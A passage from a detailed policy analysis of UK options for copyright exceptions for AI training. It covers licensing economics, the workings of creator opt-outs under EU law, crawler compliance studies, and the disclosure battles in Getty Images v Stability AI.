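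Option 1 would apply to every firm serving the UK, so it would cover models trained abroad whoever wins the appeal. In its consultation paper, the UK Government (2024) did not say how it would enforce this, and admitted that such models might be difficult to keep out. In 2026 it suggested either changing the import rules or imposing a market condition.

The table also shows that Option 3 would reduce the incentive to train abroad but not remove it. If the High Court's ruling stands, a developer that trains in the UK would have to respect opt-outs under UK law, while a competitor that trains abroad would not. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) argues that the ruling already encourages companies to train elsewhere and bring in the finished model, contrary to the government's ambition to make AI breakthroughs in Britain.

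A win for Getty would restrict the supply of foreign-trained models in the UK only where people download them. Companies that sell access through a website would therefore have little need of a UK exception, whether Getty wins or loses.

### What the government could and could not estimate

The UK government did not put a monetary value on any of the four options in its March 2026 impact assessment. Officials compared them with two scenarios in which UK law stays the same. In one, developers keep training in countries with permissive laws and buy few licences for material that is openly available online. In the other, foreign court rulings, new laws or better technical barriers lead them to buy more.

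The large figures in the assessment describe whole industries, not the effects of copyright reform:

- The creative industries produced £146 billion of economic output in 2024. Software and computer services, including some AI developers, accounted for £62 billion of this.
- The AI sector might produce £20 billion to £90 billion in 2030.
- Wider use of AI might add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030, based on estimates of productivity growth from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

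Officials calculated the AI sector's projected range from its 2024 output of £11.8 billion, assuming growth of 10% to 40% a year based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. Six years of growth gives about £21 billion at 10% and about £89 billion at 40%, with no adjustment for copyright.

The estimated gain from wider AI use matters most for Option 1, because the UK could lose part of it if leading models left the market. But copyright seems to be a small obstacle to using AI under the current law. In an Office for National Statistics survey, only about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their adoption of AI.

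The government's analysis suggests that a UK exception is unlikely to bring in a large training industry at a small cost to creators. If other countries stay permissive, the exception would cost rights holders relatively little, but it would also attract little extra training because developers can already train elsewhere. If other countries move towards licensing, the exception would become more attractive to developers, and rights holders would lose more of the income they could otherwise have earned.

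The government admits large gaps in its evidence. Besides the uncertainty over opt-outs, it does not know how much copyright law holds back fine-tuning by British firms, or what most licensing deals are worth. It has commissioned research on how creative businesses license works to AI companies, and plans to ask AI firms how copyright affects them. Any bill would need a new and fuller assessment.

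### Who paid for the other evidence

The technology trade body CCIA commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to survey AI developers and investors. The results suggested that keeping the current law would limit future investment. In a survey of 500 people in the UK AI industry, 83% also said that transparency requirements would probably delay AI services or features. These answers are weak evidence of what companies would do, because the respondents had an interest in looser rules.

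Microsoft commissioned the research company Public First to survey UK firms. The survey found that 19% already did some text and data mining. Of those firms, 74% considered outside data essential to their business, and 39% said legal risks were a barrier to using more AI. This is reasonable evidence that data mining matters outside the AI industry, but it doesn't show how much of the legal risk comes from copyright.

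Comparisons between countries don't depend on companies' own claims. The UK government cites American academic research that found technology and hardware firms spend 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use. The CCIA has presented similar findings about AI investment. But countries with flexible copyright laws may also have more capital or cheaper energy, and the government warns that the CCIA's figures do not prove causation.

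The creative industries have mostly produced evidence of unlicensed use. In a report by the Independent Society of Musicians, 99% of the creators surveyed said that AI companies had scraped their work without consent, though few can have known this for certain because developers disclose so little. In a survey by DACS, the visual artists' collecting society, nearly two-thirds of artists did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI, according to Gould. Neither survey can show how much more developers would pay under a stricter law.

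Independent economists have not settled the question. In a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang, looser copyright improves AI without discouraging creators when plenty of older material exists. When material is scarce, however, people create less, which holds back later AI development. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, predicts that a full licensing requirement would greatly reduce the use of AI in the UK, but another think tank, the Social Market Foundation, expects adoption to continue "apace" whatever the UK does about copyright.

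### Energy, computing power and skills

Training a large model requires thousands of specialised processors. The UK government lists research staff, hardware and energy as the main costs of training, and copyright law affects none of these.

AI developers have taken much of their training data from the web without paying, so spending on data understates the importance of copyright. The global market for AI training datasets was worth about £2.2 billion, around 1% of the £197 billion invested in AI worldwide in 2024. A law that made developers pay for all their data would raise that share, perhaps by a lot.

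UK companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The 2014 research exception made the law on copying for AI training slightly looser during that time. Copyright therefore cannot explain the whole decline, although the same law may have become a greater obstacle as developers needed more data. The government also mentions energy costs and the availability of computing power.

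Funding and market size seem to matter more to start-ups than regulation. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, about one in three UK AI start-ups were considering moving. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, while just over 10% mentioned regulation, which covers much more than copyright.

An AI developer may train its models outside its home country. Stability AI, an English company, says it trained Stable Diffusion in the United States. A UK exception would have removed a legal obstacle to training in the UK, but Stability would still have needed a computing cluster there similar to the one it used, at a competitive price.

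Developers can design a model in London and train it in America. The British teams that help develop leading general-purpose models contribute about £2 billion a year to the economy, even though the training happens abroad. Moving the training to Britain would mean more work for British data centres, but not necessarily many more research jobs.

The case for an exception is stronger for smaller firms, which may find it hard to move their training abroad. The UK has almost 6,000 AI companies, and 70% have fewer than ten employees. An exception would let small firms use openly available works without having to find out whom to pay, but they would still have to buy specialist data that is not on the open web.

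An exception alone is therefore unlikely to bring the largest training runs to Britain. It could help small British developers, which is a worthwhile aim, but most of the investment forecasts in this debate are about development on a much larger scale.

### What the UK would be competing with

A UK exception would attract developers only if it offered them something they could not get elsewhere. The main alternatives, based largely on the UK government's account from March 2026, differ considerably:

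- In the United States, courts deciding whether copying is fair use look at the purpose of the copying, the type of work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. More than 100 cases against AI developers were under way by July 2026, according to Gould. Thomson Reuters' appeal victory in September helps rights holders, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case. Lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in such cases anyway.
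- In the EU, research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works for scientific research. Anyone may mine works for other purposes, including commercial ones, unless the owner has opted out. Both exceptions require lawful access. Courts in Hamburg have accepted that the second one can cover the copying needed to assemble a training dataset, but the EU's Court of Justice has yet to define its limits.
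- Japan allows data mining if the purpose is not to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, and if it does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Official guidance says that the exception does not cover generating material similar to protected works, using datasets sold for analysis, or copying works that the owner has protected by technical means.
- Singapore allows commercial and non-commercial data analysis, including AI training, with no opt-out. The user needs lawful access, but may use a pirated copy without knowing that it is one.

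Option 3 would make UK law roughly as permissive as that of the EU, a much larger market. Option 2 would resemble Singapore's law and could be more permissive than America's, depending on how the fair use cases are decided. A broad British exception might attract developers if American courts restricted training severely, but otherwise American developers would have little reason to move.

### What developers already pay for

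Licensing brings foreign money into the UK. The UK government counted about 14 major deals reported in 2024 in which the content provider's parent company was based in the UK. The buyers were four American AI companies. If a broad exception reduced such deals, most of the saving would go to developers abroad. A British developer that no longer had to pay a British publisher would gain what the publisher lost, and the UK would save only the cost of negotiating.

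How much income is at risk depends on what the developer is buying. The table shows how the terms of Option 2 would apply to a developer training AI models in the UK.

| What the developer pays for | Example | Would it still have to pay under Option 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing works to users | Getty's pictures in ChatGPT | Yes, because the exception covers copying for analysis, not publication |
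| Material it cannot otherwise get | A private archive | Yes, for access |
| Material available by subscription | A publisher's research journals | Yes, for the subscription, but perhaps not for a separate training licence |
| Training on pages open to everyone | Pictures on a photographer's website | No |

Most known licensing deals seem to concern private or restricted material, so an exception would threaten less existing income than campaigners sometimes suggest. It could have a larger effect on future income from the open web. Copyright owners could respond by putting more work behind paywalls or raising subscription prices to cover data mining.

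The discussion website Reddit shows that restricting access can create a market even without a change in copyright law. It began requiring web crawlers to get authorisation before copying its pages, then made large licensing deals with Google and OpenAI. Restricting access works for a company that controls a huge website and can afford to pursue those who ignore its rules, but it is less useful to an illustrator whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Reddit's users also write the posts themselves and grant the company a licence when they sign up.

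#### Getty's agreement with OpenAI

The deal Getty announced with OpenAI in June 2026 belongs in the first row of the table. Getty's pictures can appear in ChatGPT's search results, but OpenAI may not use them to train any of its tools. A ChatGPT user who wants to reproduce one of the pictures still has to buy a licence from Getty. The companies have not published the full terms, so the price is unknown.

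Gould points out that the arrangement gives Getty a new source of income without improving a product that might compete with it. Most earlier deals with news agencies and publishers were for training. Shutterstock, another image library, has sought partnerships with OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon.

#### Prices

Few prices for training licences are public. The publisher HarperCollins's agreement with Microsoft reportedly pays authors $2,500 for each book used in training, and hundreds of authors accepted. That is a substantial payment for a book that no longer sells, but it would be hard to pay the same rate for everything a large developer wants.

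*AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement after a judge found that it had stored more than seven million pirated books. Licensing seven million books at HarperCollins's reported rate would cost $17.5 billion, though the real bill would probably be lower because many books would be worth less to a developer. The settlement shows that a developer can pay a large sum if it has enough at stake, but it is not a guide to licence prices because it resolved a dispute about piracy.

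Option 1 would make developers pay more, at least those that stayed in the UK market. The largest could absorb the cost or pass it on to customers. Small firms would find it harder to pay for their own licences and for the models they build on. Option 2 would put more of the burden on creators, who would lose income and have fewer chances to refuse the use of their work. Under Option 3, the split between developers and creators would depend on how many creators managed to opt out.

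### What reaches individual creators

The median visual artist in the UK earned £12,500 in 2024, so even a modest payment could help. But so many works are involved that even a modest payment to each artist would be difficult to achieve. LAION-5B, the dataset Stability used as its source, lists 5.85 billion pictures. Licensing them all at a penny each would cost £58.5 million, which a large developer could afford, but a photographer with 1,000 pictures in the dataset would get £10.

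The price would have to be £1.25 a picture for that photographer to receive £1,250, a tenth of the median artist's income. The whole dataset would cost about £7.3 billion, more than three times the global market for AI training data. Developers could train on fewer pictures and pay more for each, but then most photographers would receive nothing. Licensing open web images in bulk therefore cannot replace much of an ordinary artist's income, even if developers pay for every picture. Creators whose work is scarce or especially useful for training could earn more.

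Individual negotiation is impractical at these prices because a contract would cost more than the licence. Collective licences would reduce that cost. Publishers already have the first stage of a collective licence, and Gould suggests that DACS could negotiate blanket licences for visual artists. Licensing also depends on developers seeking licences, and the Association of Independent Music told the government's consultation that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent record labels.

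When a large company licenses other people's work, its contracts determine who gets the money. Getty told the government that in its AI licences "all licensed content is allocated a share of licensing fees", but that doesn't show how large the shares are or how much of each one reaches the photographer. For most of the major deals, the government could not tell how much, if anything, freelancers and small businesses received.

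Publishers, labels or picture agencies may also have already given permission on creators' behalf. Many creators signed contracts with them long before generative AI existed, and broad wording in those contracts may cover it. The Council of Music Makers wants music makers' consent to be "explicit, specific and meaningful" and not taken from "generic terms in old agreements".

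## Can creators opt out in practice?

The EU adopted an exception similar to Option 3 in its 2019 copyright directive. The EU's experience suggests that opting out can work for a publisher that runs its own website but works badly for a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites.

An opt-out has four steps:

1. The rights holder reserves the right to use the work for data mining, in a form that software can read.
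2. The developer's crawler, the program that visits web pages and downloads them, looks for the reservation.
3. The developer leaves the work out of its training data, including any copies it got elsewhere.
4. Somebody checks that it did.

The last step depends on what developers disclose. The first three can fail even if everyone acts in good faith.

These failures matter less under current UK law, because copyright owners keep all their rights without having to opt out. Under Option 3, developers could train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out.

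### Signals on a website, in a file and for a work

| Where the signal is | What the owner does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website (robots.txt) | Lists the crawlers that should stay away | Copies on other sites, and crawlers that are not on the list or ignore it |
| File (metadata or a watermark) | Embeds a notice in the picture itself | Copies that have lost the notice, and developers that don't look for it |
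| Work (a registry) | Enters the work in a database that developers consult | Unregistered works, and altered copies that the developer fails to match |

Robots.txt is a text file at the root of a website, and almost every crawler operator knows the format. The large developers use different crawler names for different jobs. OpenAI, for example, collects training data with GPTBot and indexes pages for search with OAI-SearchBot, so a newspaper can block GPTBot without disappearing from ChatGPT's search results. But the newspaper has to know the names and keep its list up to date. It could instead block every crawler except those it names, but might then block useful ones it doesn't know about. Each file covers only its own host, so pictures stored on a separate subdomain need their own file.

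An opt-out notice in an image's metadata can stay with the image when it is copied to other websites. Adobe told the UK government that its preferred standard, Content Credentials, can attach a "do not train" tag to a single image. The Association of Photographers replied that such data "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable", and that platforms often remove it when somebody uploads a picture. UK law prohibits deliberately removing rights information to facilitate infringement, but that probably doesn't apply to a website that discards metadata whenever it shrinks an image.

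A watermark embedded in an image's pixels is harder to lose than metadata, but it works as an opt-out only if developers check for it. Getty's visible watermarks did not keep its photographs out of Stable Diffusion's training data, and the model learned to reproduce the watermarks.

A registry deals best with copies that have already spread, because a developer can search its existing dataset for a registered work even if the work's metadata has been removed or changed. This requires software that recognises the work. The BPI points out that Stability AI used such software to remove copyright recordings before training its music model, Stable Audio Open. Microsoft's child protection software does something similar for photographs. The harder problems are paying for the registry, persuading developers to use it and stopping people from registering works they don't own.

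### One photograph on forty websites

Suppose a freelance photographer licenses a picture of a flood to forty news websites. Twenty-five of them block every known training crawler, five block only OpenAI's, and ten have no reservation. She has also embedded a notice in the file, but many of the websites' publishing systems remove it. A developer other than OpenAI then sends out a crawler that obeys every signal it finds:

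- It skips the 25 copies on sites that block it.
- It can reach the other 15. If her notice survives on seven of these, and the developer checks metadata, it discards them.
- It keeps the remaining eight.

The developer obeyed a signal on 32 of the 40 copies but still has the picture, because it needed only one copy without a signal. If each site independently had a 95% chance of carrying a working rights reservation, the chance that all 40 did would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99% per site, it would be about 67%.

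The photographer could argue that she has reserved her rights in the picture, wherever copies of it appear. The German version of the exception gives her some support, because it applies only if the copyright holder "has not reserved such rights", in the translation in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The developer would reply that its software can't act on a notice on a page it never visited. The developer's argument seems stronger unless there is a registry, since the law also requires online reservations to be machine-readable.

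A photographer could license her picture only to sites that agree to block training crawlers. A large agency might get this condition accepted, but a freelancer probably couldn't insist on it. The sites may also be able to reserve rights for her. *Kneschke/LAION*, a note in a Dutch copyright journal on a German case about the LAION dataset, records the first court's view that a licensee can make a valid reservation (*Kneschke/LAION* (2025)). But nobody can get a promise to block crawlers from a stranger who reposts the picture on social media.

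If ten websites showing a creator's picture first add reservations in March, a developer may already have copied it in January. The EU directive's data mining exception allowed that copying, and the developer can keep the copies for as long as data mining requires. A new training run would copy the picture again into the processors' memory, so the creator could argue that the later reservation applies to that run. OpenAI seems to expect this argument, since it complained to the UK government about having to check for new opt-outs before each run. A developer using a list of web addresses such as LAION-5B has to download the pictures again, so a new reservation could stop it from copying them if its software checks for reservations.

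If a rights holder opts a photograph out after a model has been trained, the developer can leave it out of the next model but can't simply remove it from the existing one.

A creator might still have a claim if the model had memorised her picture. Morrison Foerster reports that the Munich court in *GEMA v Suno* held that the exception does not cover memorised works. On that view, failing to opt out does not give a developer permission to store a work in its model.

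### What counts as an opt-out in the EU

The leading case concerns the dataset behind Stable Diffusion. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION in Hamburg after it downloaded a preview of one of his photographs in the second half of 2021 to check whether the caption matched the picture. The preview was on a photo agency's website, whose terms prohibited using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site for any purpose. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* quotes the full clause.

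He has lost twice, but the two courts disagreed about the opt-out. In September 2024, the regional court held that LAION could rely on the separate exception for scientific research. It also suggested in passing that the agency's terms might be a valid opt-out from the general exception, because language models can interpret ordinary prose.

The appeal court ruled in December 2025 that both exceptions protected LAION. It held that software had to be able to interpret an opt-out's wording well enough to exclude the work automatically, not merely capture the words, and that Kneschke had not shown this was possible in 2021.

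That test depends on the technology available when the copying takes place. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about copying done in 2025. This seems right, because a developer whose chatbot can summarise a contract would struggle to argue that no software can understand a ban on bots. Reading the terms of millions of websites would take some resources, but a developer would need to read each site's terms only occasionally, not for every picture. Still, a photographer has to choose how to opt out before she knows which forms of opt-out a court will decide software could read.

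The ruling also shows that even a better-worded opt-out would not prevent copying under the research exception, which Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* calls "broad and unrestricted". A non-profit group can therefore analyse pictures whose owners have opted out and publish a list of the pictures' web addresses. The appeal court did not object that commercial developers could use LAION's list. However, a company that downloads the pictures makes its own copies and would normally have to respect opt-outs.

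Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The court's decision is due on 17 December (Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026)). It may not settle anything, because the court was "poised" to send the case to the EU's Court of Justice, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* reported after the hearing (Preiss, 2026).

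Courts elsewhere in the EU have taken different approaches. In 2024, a court in Amsterdam said that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation of rights in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in a website's published data policy. Neither case was about AI training, but under these rulings a small publisher relying on its terms of use might have opted out in Denmark but not in the Netherlands.

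Advocate General Szpunar's November opinion makes a valid opt-out more important, because he thinks the general exception usually covers training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he would still require lawful access, which excludes obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. An unauthorised copy of the flood photograph on an ordinary blog would be much harder for a crawler to identify.

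The EU's code of practice for AI developers is clearer than the case law. Developers that sign it promise to follow robots.txt when crawling and to identify and respect rights reservations in file metadata. This gives owners two definite ways to opt out, but metadata is easily lost, and robots.txt is controlled by whoever runs the website, who may not be the copyright owner.

### How many sites opt out, and do crawlers comply?

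Whether websites opt out depends heavily on what they are for. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, took a random sample of 600 start-ups' websites and read their robots.txt files on 7 October 2026. Of the 569 sites with a usable result:

- 467 (82%) did not name any of the 14 main AI crawlers.
- 18 (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler from at least one of the six pages tested.
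- Two blocked all seven training crawlers.

The last figure is the most worrying for creators because 16 of the 18 sites that blocked a training crawler left at least one other unblocked. Some may have done so deliberately, but any that meant to refuse training altogether would have failed.

The low rate of blocking is weak evidence of what creators want, because software start-ups want people to find their websites and mostly publish marketing there. Mehri and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject, since they run a company that measures visibility in AI search, but they fixed their main method in advance. News websites block AI crawlers much more often. The study summarises earlier research which found that a large share of the most popular news websites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawler by the end of 2023.

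The evidence on compliance is mixed. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked crawlers first to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to visit only certain pages, and finally to visit none. Compliance among AI search crawlers fell from about 90% to 67% and then to 35%. The first figure may overstate compliance, since a crawler that visits rarely will obey a waiting rule without reading it. These crawlers were collecting pages for search, so the results do not directly measure how training crawlers behave.

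*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) summarises other research that found the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. Both findings can be true if the best-known companies comply more often than the rest.

Studies of this kind also depend on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. The News Media Association told the UK government that some developers impersonate reputable bots or human readers and switch internet addresses to avoid detection. The association represents publishers in dispute with AI companies, but if it is right, these disguised crawlers don't appear in the figures under their developers' names. Some bad behaviour may also be wrongly blamed on honest companies, because anyone can use the name of their crawler.

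The technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". To keep a crawler out, a website has to refuse its connection. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, has offered this since July 2025 and blocks AI crawlers by default, according to the UK government. Some start-ups with permissive robots.txt files may therefore be blocking crawlers in a way that Mehri and colleagues could not see.

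### Can better standards solve the problem?

Developers say these early problems are temporary. Google told the UK government that website owners "understand robots.txt and its mechanisms", and Meta also supports robots.txt. Most AI developers want industry bodies to improve the standard, and they warn that a law requiring one format would soon be out of date. The Startup Coalition adds that complicated opt-outs would cost small developers more than large ones.

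The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for owners to refuse a whole category of use, such as training, without listing every crawler. But its working group has struggled to agree on the categories. By December 2025 its draft defined only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and neither was close to consensus, according to Paul Keller of Open Future, one of the draft's editors. In March 2026 the UK government reported that the group still disagreed about how to treat chatbots that look up pages while answering.

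Others have gone ahead without the IETF. In September 2025 Cloudflare introduced content signals, extra lines in robots.txt that let site owners set separate permissions for training, search and use in AI answers. A group backed mainly by American publishers followed in December with Really Simple Licensing, which also lets owners state a price. At least four other systems offer some kind of opt-out. Owners can't be sure which of them a developer will read, and few have adopted the new ones. Only 4.6% of the start-up sites had a content signal.

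The European Commission may be able to standardise how creators opt out. In December 2025 it was consulting on a list of generally accepted opt-out formats that developers would have to recognise under the AI Act. It has also commissioned a feasibility study for a central registry of opt-outs. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the European Parliament has called for the EU's intellectual property office to help manage opt-outs, in a non-binding resolution.

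The developers' reply is right about much of the technology. An agreed vocabulary would remove the need to list crawlers by name, and a registry would deal with most copies on other people's websites. But both work only if developers have to use them, because a voluntary registry would mainly restrain companies already willing to comply. Most developers oppose legislation that would require them to use either one.

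In its March 2026 report, the UK government acknowledges that current tools "do not support all right holders' needs". Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) notes that the government stopped preferring Option 3 partly because of doubts about whether owners could opt out effectively. The government now plans to develop best practice with industry and encourage people to adopt existing tools, while keeping regulation under review. It also expects British creators to benefit from the EU's rules, because developers are likely to use the same technical systems everywhere.

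These tools would also matter under a narrower exception. The government suggested that whether a developer follows good technical practice could help determine if it had accessed a work lawfully. But stronger barriers could also keep out ordinary readers if more websites respond to AI by putting their pages behind subscriptions.

### Who should have to act first?

Many of the creators' objections are practical, and a well-designed law could meet them:

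- Small rights holders lack the time and knowledge to opt out. Website hosts could offer a simple tick box, as some already do, and collecting societies could register their members' works in bulk.
- Websites remove metadata. Parliament could require large platforms to preserve it.
- Developers ignore reservations. Parliament could provide for damages or fines, as many creative organisations have asked.
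- Owners don't control every copy. Parliament could make developers check their datasets against a registry before each training run.

This system would be much more demanding than Option 3's supporters usually describe, and small developers would bear some of the cost. It also would not help people whose work has already been used to train a model. They would need compensation or a right to have the model withdrawn.

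The objection in principle is that an opt-out requires the creator to act, when the AI developer should have to ask. Copyright arises automatically, so a photographer does not have to tell every publisher in advance not to print her pictures. Under an opt-out, a retired illustrator who has never heard of AI crawlers would lose the right to refuse because she did nothing, even if the opt-out registry worked perfectly.

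UK law already allows silence to count as permission in some cases. With the government's approval, a collecting society can run an extended collective licensing scheme, which covers non-members' works unless they opt out, though no such scheme is in operation. Users pay for the licence, so a photographer who does nothing can still be owed money, whereas under Option 3 she would have no right to payment for the training. The objection is therefore strongest against an opt-out without payment.

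Developers, by contrast, argue that training takes only patterns that nobody owns, so they never needed permission and an opt-out is a concession to creators. A technical standard cannot settle whether they need permission.

A right to refuse is also of little use to people who would lose too much by exercising it. Schrepel, a law professor, criticises Szpunar's opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with Google, when he says no competition authority has found that they can (*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, 2026). His criticism concerns news in chatbot answers, where a publisher that refuses may lose readers. Refusing only training should carry less risk, because Google lets websites do so without leaving its search engine. But an illustrator who relies on a social media platform to find clients may have to accept its decisions about crawlers.

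## How can rights holders learn what a model was trained on, and where?

An opt-out is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can check the training data, and so is existing copyright law. To sue in the UK over training, a photographer has to show that the developer copied her work and did so in the UK, but no UK law requires developers to publish what they copied or where.

Getty's case against Stability AI is the best British evidence of how much it matters to know what a model was trained on and where. Getty could learn from public documents roughly what Stable Diffusion was trained on. But Getty took two and a half years, and most of a trial, to accept that it could not prove any of the training had happened in the UK.

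### What the public documents revealed

Each version of Stable Diffusion came with a model card, a short public description of the model. The cards for the first versions listed the LAION-5B dataset. The card for version 2.0 listed a subset of it and credited Stability's own DeepFloyd team with creating it. LAION had published its list of web addresses, so Getty could search it for its own pages.

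The High Court noted in its main judgment that the model cards for the later XL versions of Stable Diffusion no longer recorded how the models were trained. Getty had already sued by the time those versions came out, but this may not be why the information was left out.

Stability's own records were not much clearer. One of its witnesses, Mr Wagrez, said he was generally aware that the company had used LAION datasets but could not identify which ones were used for which version. Getty's lawyers had to work this out from internal documents. According to SCL, Getty later called the use of its works in training a key finding of the judgment, but Stability had already admitted using at least some of them.

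### The search for British training

Getty had much less evidence about where training took place. Freshfields' *High Court refuses Stability AI's application for summary judgment* explains that Getty relied on where Stability's employees were based to infer that training had happened in the UK.

When Stability tried to end the claim in 2023, its founder, Emad Mostaque, told the court he was confident that no UK employee had ever worked on developing or training the model. The Fashion Law reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith thought his evidence might be "inaccurate, or incomplete", and that inconsistencies with other evidence cast doubt on his credibility. But she also said, in a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, that the evidence before her would have given "strong support" to a finding of no UK training if this had been the trial. She could not yet rule out that Getty would find better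 evidence.

Getty then had to wait for disclosure, the stage of an English lawsuit at which each side hands over relevant documents. Stability provided its first documents in November 2024 with parts blacked out, and the full versions in January 2025. There were about 9,000 documents, totalling 78,000 pages.

On 4 April 2025, about nine weeks before the trial, Getty served a 28-page statement setting out its case on training and development. In a footnote, Getty conceded that the final training runs had not taken place in the UK. This limited that case to the earlier work of assembling, filtering and testing the data, which can also involve copying pictures.

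The High Court judge ruled on the statement on 1 May in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She called Getty's original claim "little more than a placeholder" but accepted that it had been justified before disclosure, because Stability held all the relevant information. Once Getty had the documents, it needed to say who had copied what, and how.

Getty's most detailed attempt to show copying in the UK concerned the DeepFloyd team, three of whose four members lived and worked there. In a YouTube presentation from April 2023, two of them showed images from a LAION dataset in notebook software, which displays code alongside its results. Getty reasoned that displaying the images had probably saved copies on a computer in the UK. It also argued that the team must have downloaded sample sets of pictures to test its filters.

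Both presenters denied downloading LAION images or working on Stable Diffusion. No document mentioned the sample sets, and the judge thought it fanciful that they had existed without being found, since the disclosure search terms included "dataset".

Getty's other leads were weaker. According to one document, two UK employees were hired to "curate data", but they were working on data belonging to Stability's paying clients. Another concerned a plan to have an outside company label images, but Getty did not know whether the plan had gone beyond a trial.

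The ruling divided the statement as follows:

| Part of Getty's statement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Definitions | Allowed |
| Which datasets and Getty works Stability used | Allowed, without two newly named datasets, except for material in one that came from LAION |
| Stability's alleged failure to keep and disclose records | Refused: Getty gave no particulars |
| The DeepFloyd team's work | Refused: too late for Stability to answer fairly |
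| Other alleged downloading in the UK | Refused: mostly speculative, and too late |

The judge did not rule out the alleged copying, and Getty could still question Stability's witnesses about the documents at trial. *A win for AI developers?* (Stait, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) reports that those witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded training datasets onto computers or servers in the UK. In a letter of 20 June, quoted in the High Court's December ruling, Getty said its decision to abandon the claims reflected "the impact of oral evidence".

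### What earlier disclosure would have changed

*Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that each side had spent more than £7 million by December 2025. Including the first payment of almost £4.4 million towards Stability's costs, Getty's bill is at least £11.4 million unless it wins its appeal. These sums cover the whole case, including the trade mark claim, and there is no separate figure for the dispute over training.

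Getty was responsible for some of the expense. It had budgeted for 30,000 documents and received fewer than 10,000. Its lawyers had finished reviewing them by mid-February, and the judge found no good reason why the statement took until April.

Rights holders often cite the case as proof that they need transparency, sometimes claiming more than it supports. As far as anyone has been able to show, Stability trained the model abroad, so earlier disclosure would have ended Getty's training claim sooner but would not have won it. That would still have been worth millions of pounds to both companies, and it might have led Getty to focus from the start on the American case or on a claim under foreign law.

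Stability had, in a sense, disclosed the location. The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI to go* reported that, after the 2023 ruling, a spokesperson said Stable Diffusion "was not trained in the UK". Getty had no reason to take this on trust, particularly after the judge's comments about Mostaque. For Getty to rely on it, the statement would have needed supporting records and a penalty if it was wrong.

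A rights holder who knows the country where a model was trained may still not know which court to sue in. Getty filed its American case in Delaware in February 2023, and Stability objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The parties spent a year gathering evidence on that question alone. In August 2025, before the court had ruled on the objection, Getty dropped the case and filed a new one in California.

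### Disclosure rules in the EU and California

The EU and California already require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training data that is "sufficiently detailed" and follows a template the European Commission's AI Office issued in July 2025. California's Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act requires developers to post a "high-level summary" on their websites. The table is based on the UK government's account of both laws.

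| | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Datasets | Types and amounts of data, when the developer acquired them, and the main public datasets, with a link or other identifier for large ones | Sources and owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Copyright | How the developer deals with opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected material |
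| Web crawlers | Names, purposes and the type of content collected | No specific duty |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |
| Country where the copying took place | Not listed | Not listed |

Under the EU template, Stability would have to identify the LAION datasets used to train a new model, which is about as much as it disclosed voluntarily in 2022 and more than it put on the XL model cards. A photographer could then search LAION's list for her pages. If the developer had built a private dataset instead, she might learn only that it had collected photographs from the web.

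Neither law would have resolved Getty's main difficulty, because neither seems to require developers to disclose where the copying happened. This matters less in the EU, whose rules apply to any general-purpose model on its market. It would be a serious gap in a British law meant to help people sue for infringement, since UK copyright covers only copying in the UK. Listing the countries where a developer downloaded, stored and trained on its data would add only a few lines to a summary.

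Both laws can help people outside their territory. British developers must comply to sell in those markets, and British photographers can read whatever companies publish there. The UK government expects some benefit from this and is watching how the rules work. Participants in its technical working group on transparency, which met in late 2025, said the EU system was still becoming established.

### Proposals for the UK

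#### A duty to disclose

In 2025 the Lords tried to create a British disclosure rule through amendments it sent to the Commons. One amendment would have made the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, responsible for AI and copyright as well. The UK government objects that the office currently has neither that role nor the money for it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has no copyright remit. The Competition and Markets Authority can impose conditions only on firms with "strategic market status". In March 2026 it was consulting on making Google explain how its AI search results use publishers' content, but it could not extend that rule to every developer.

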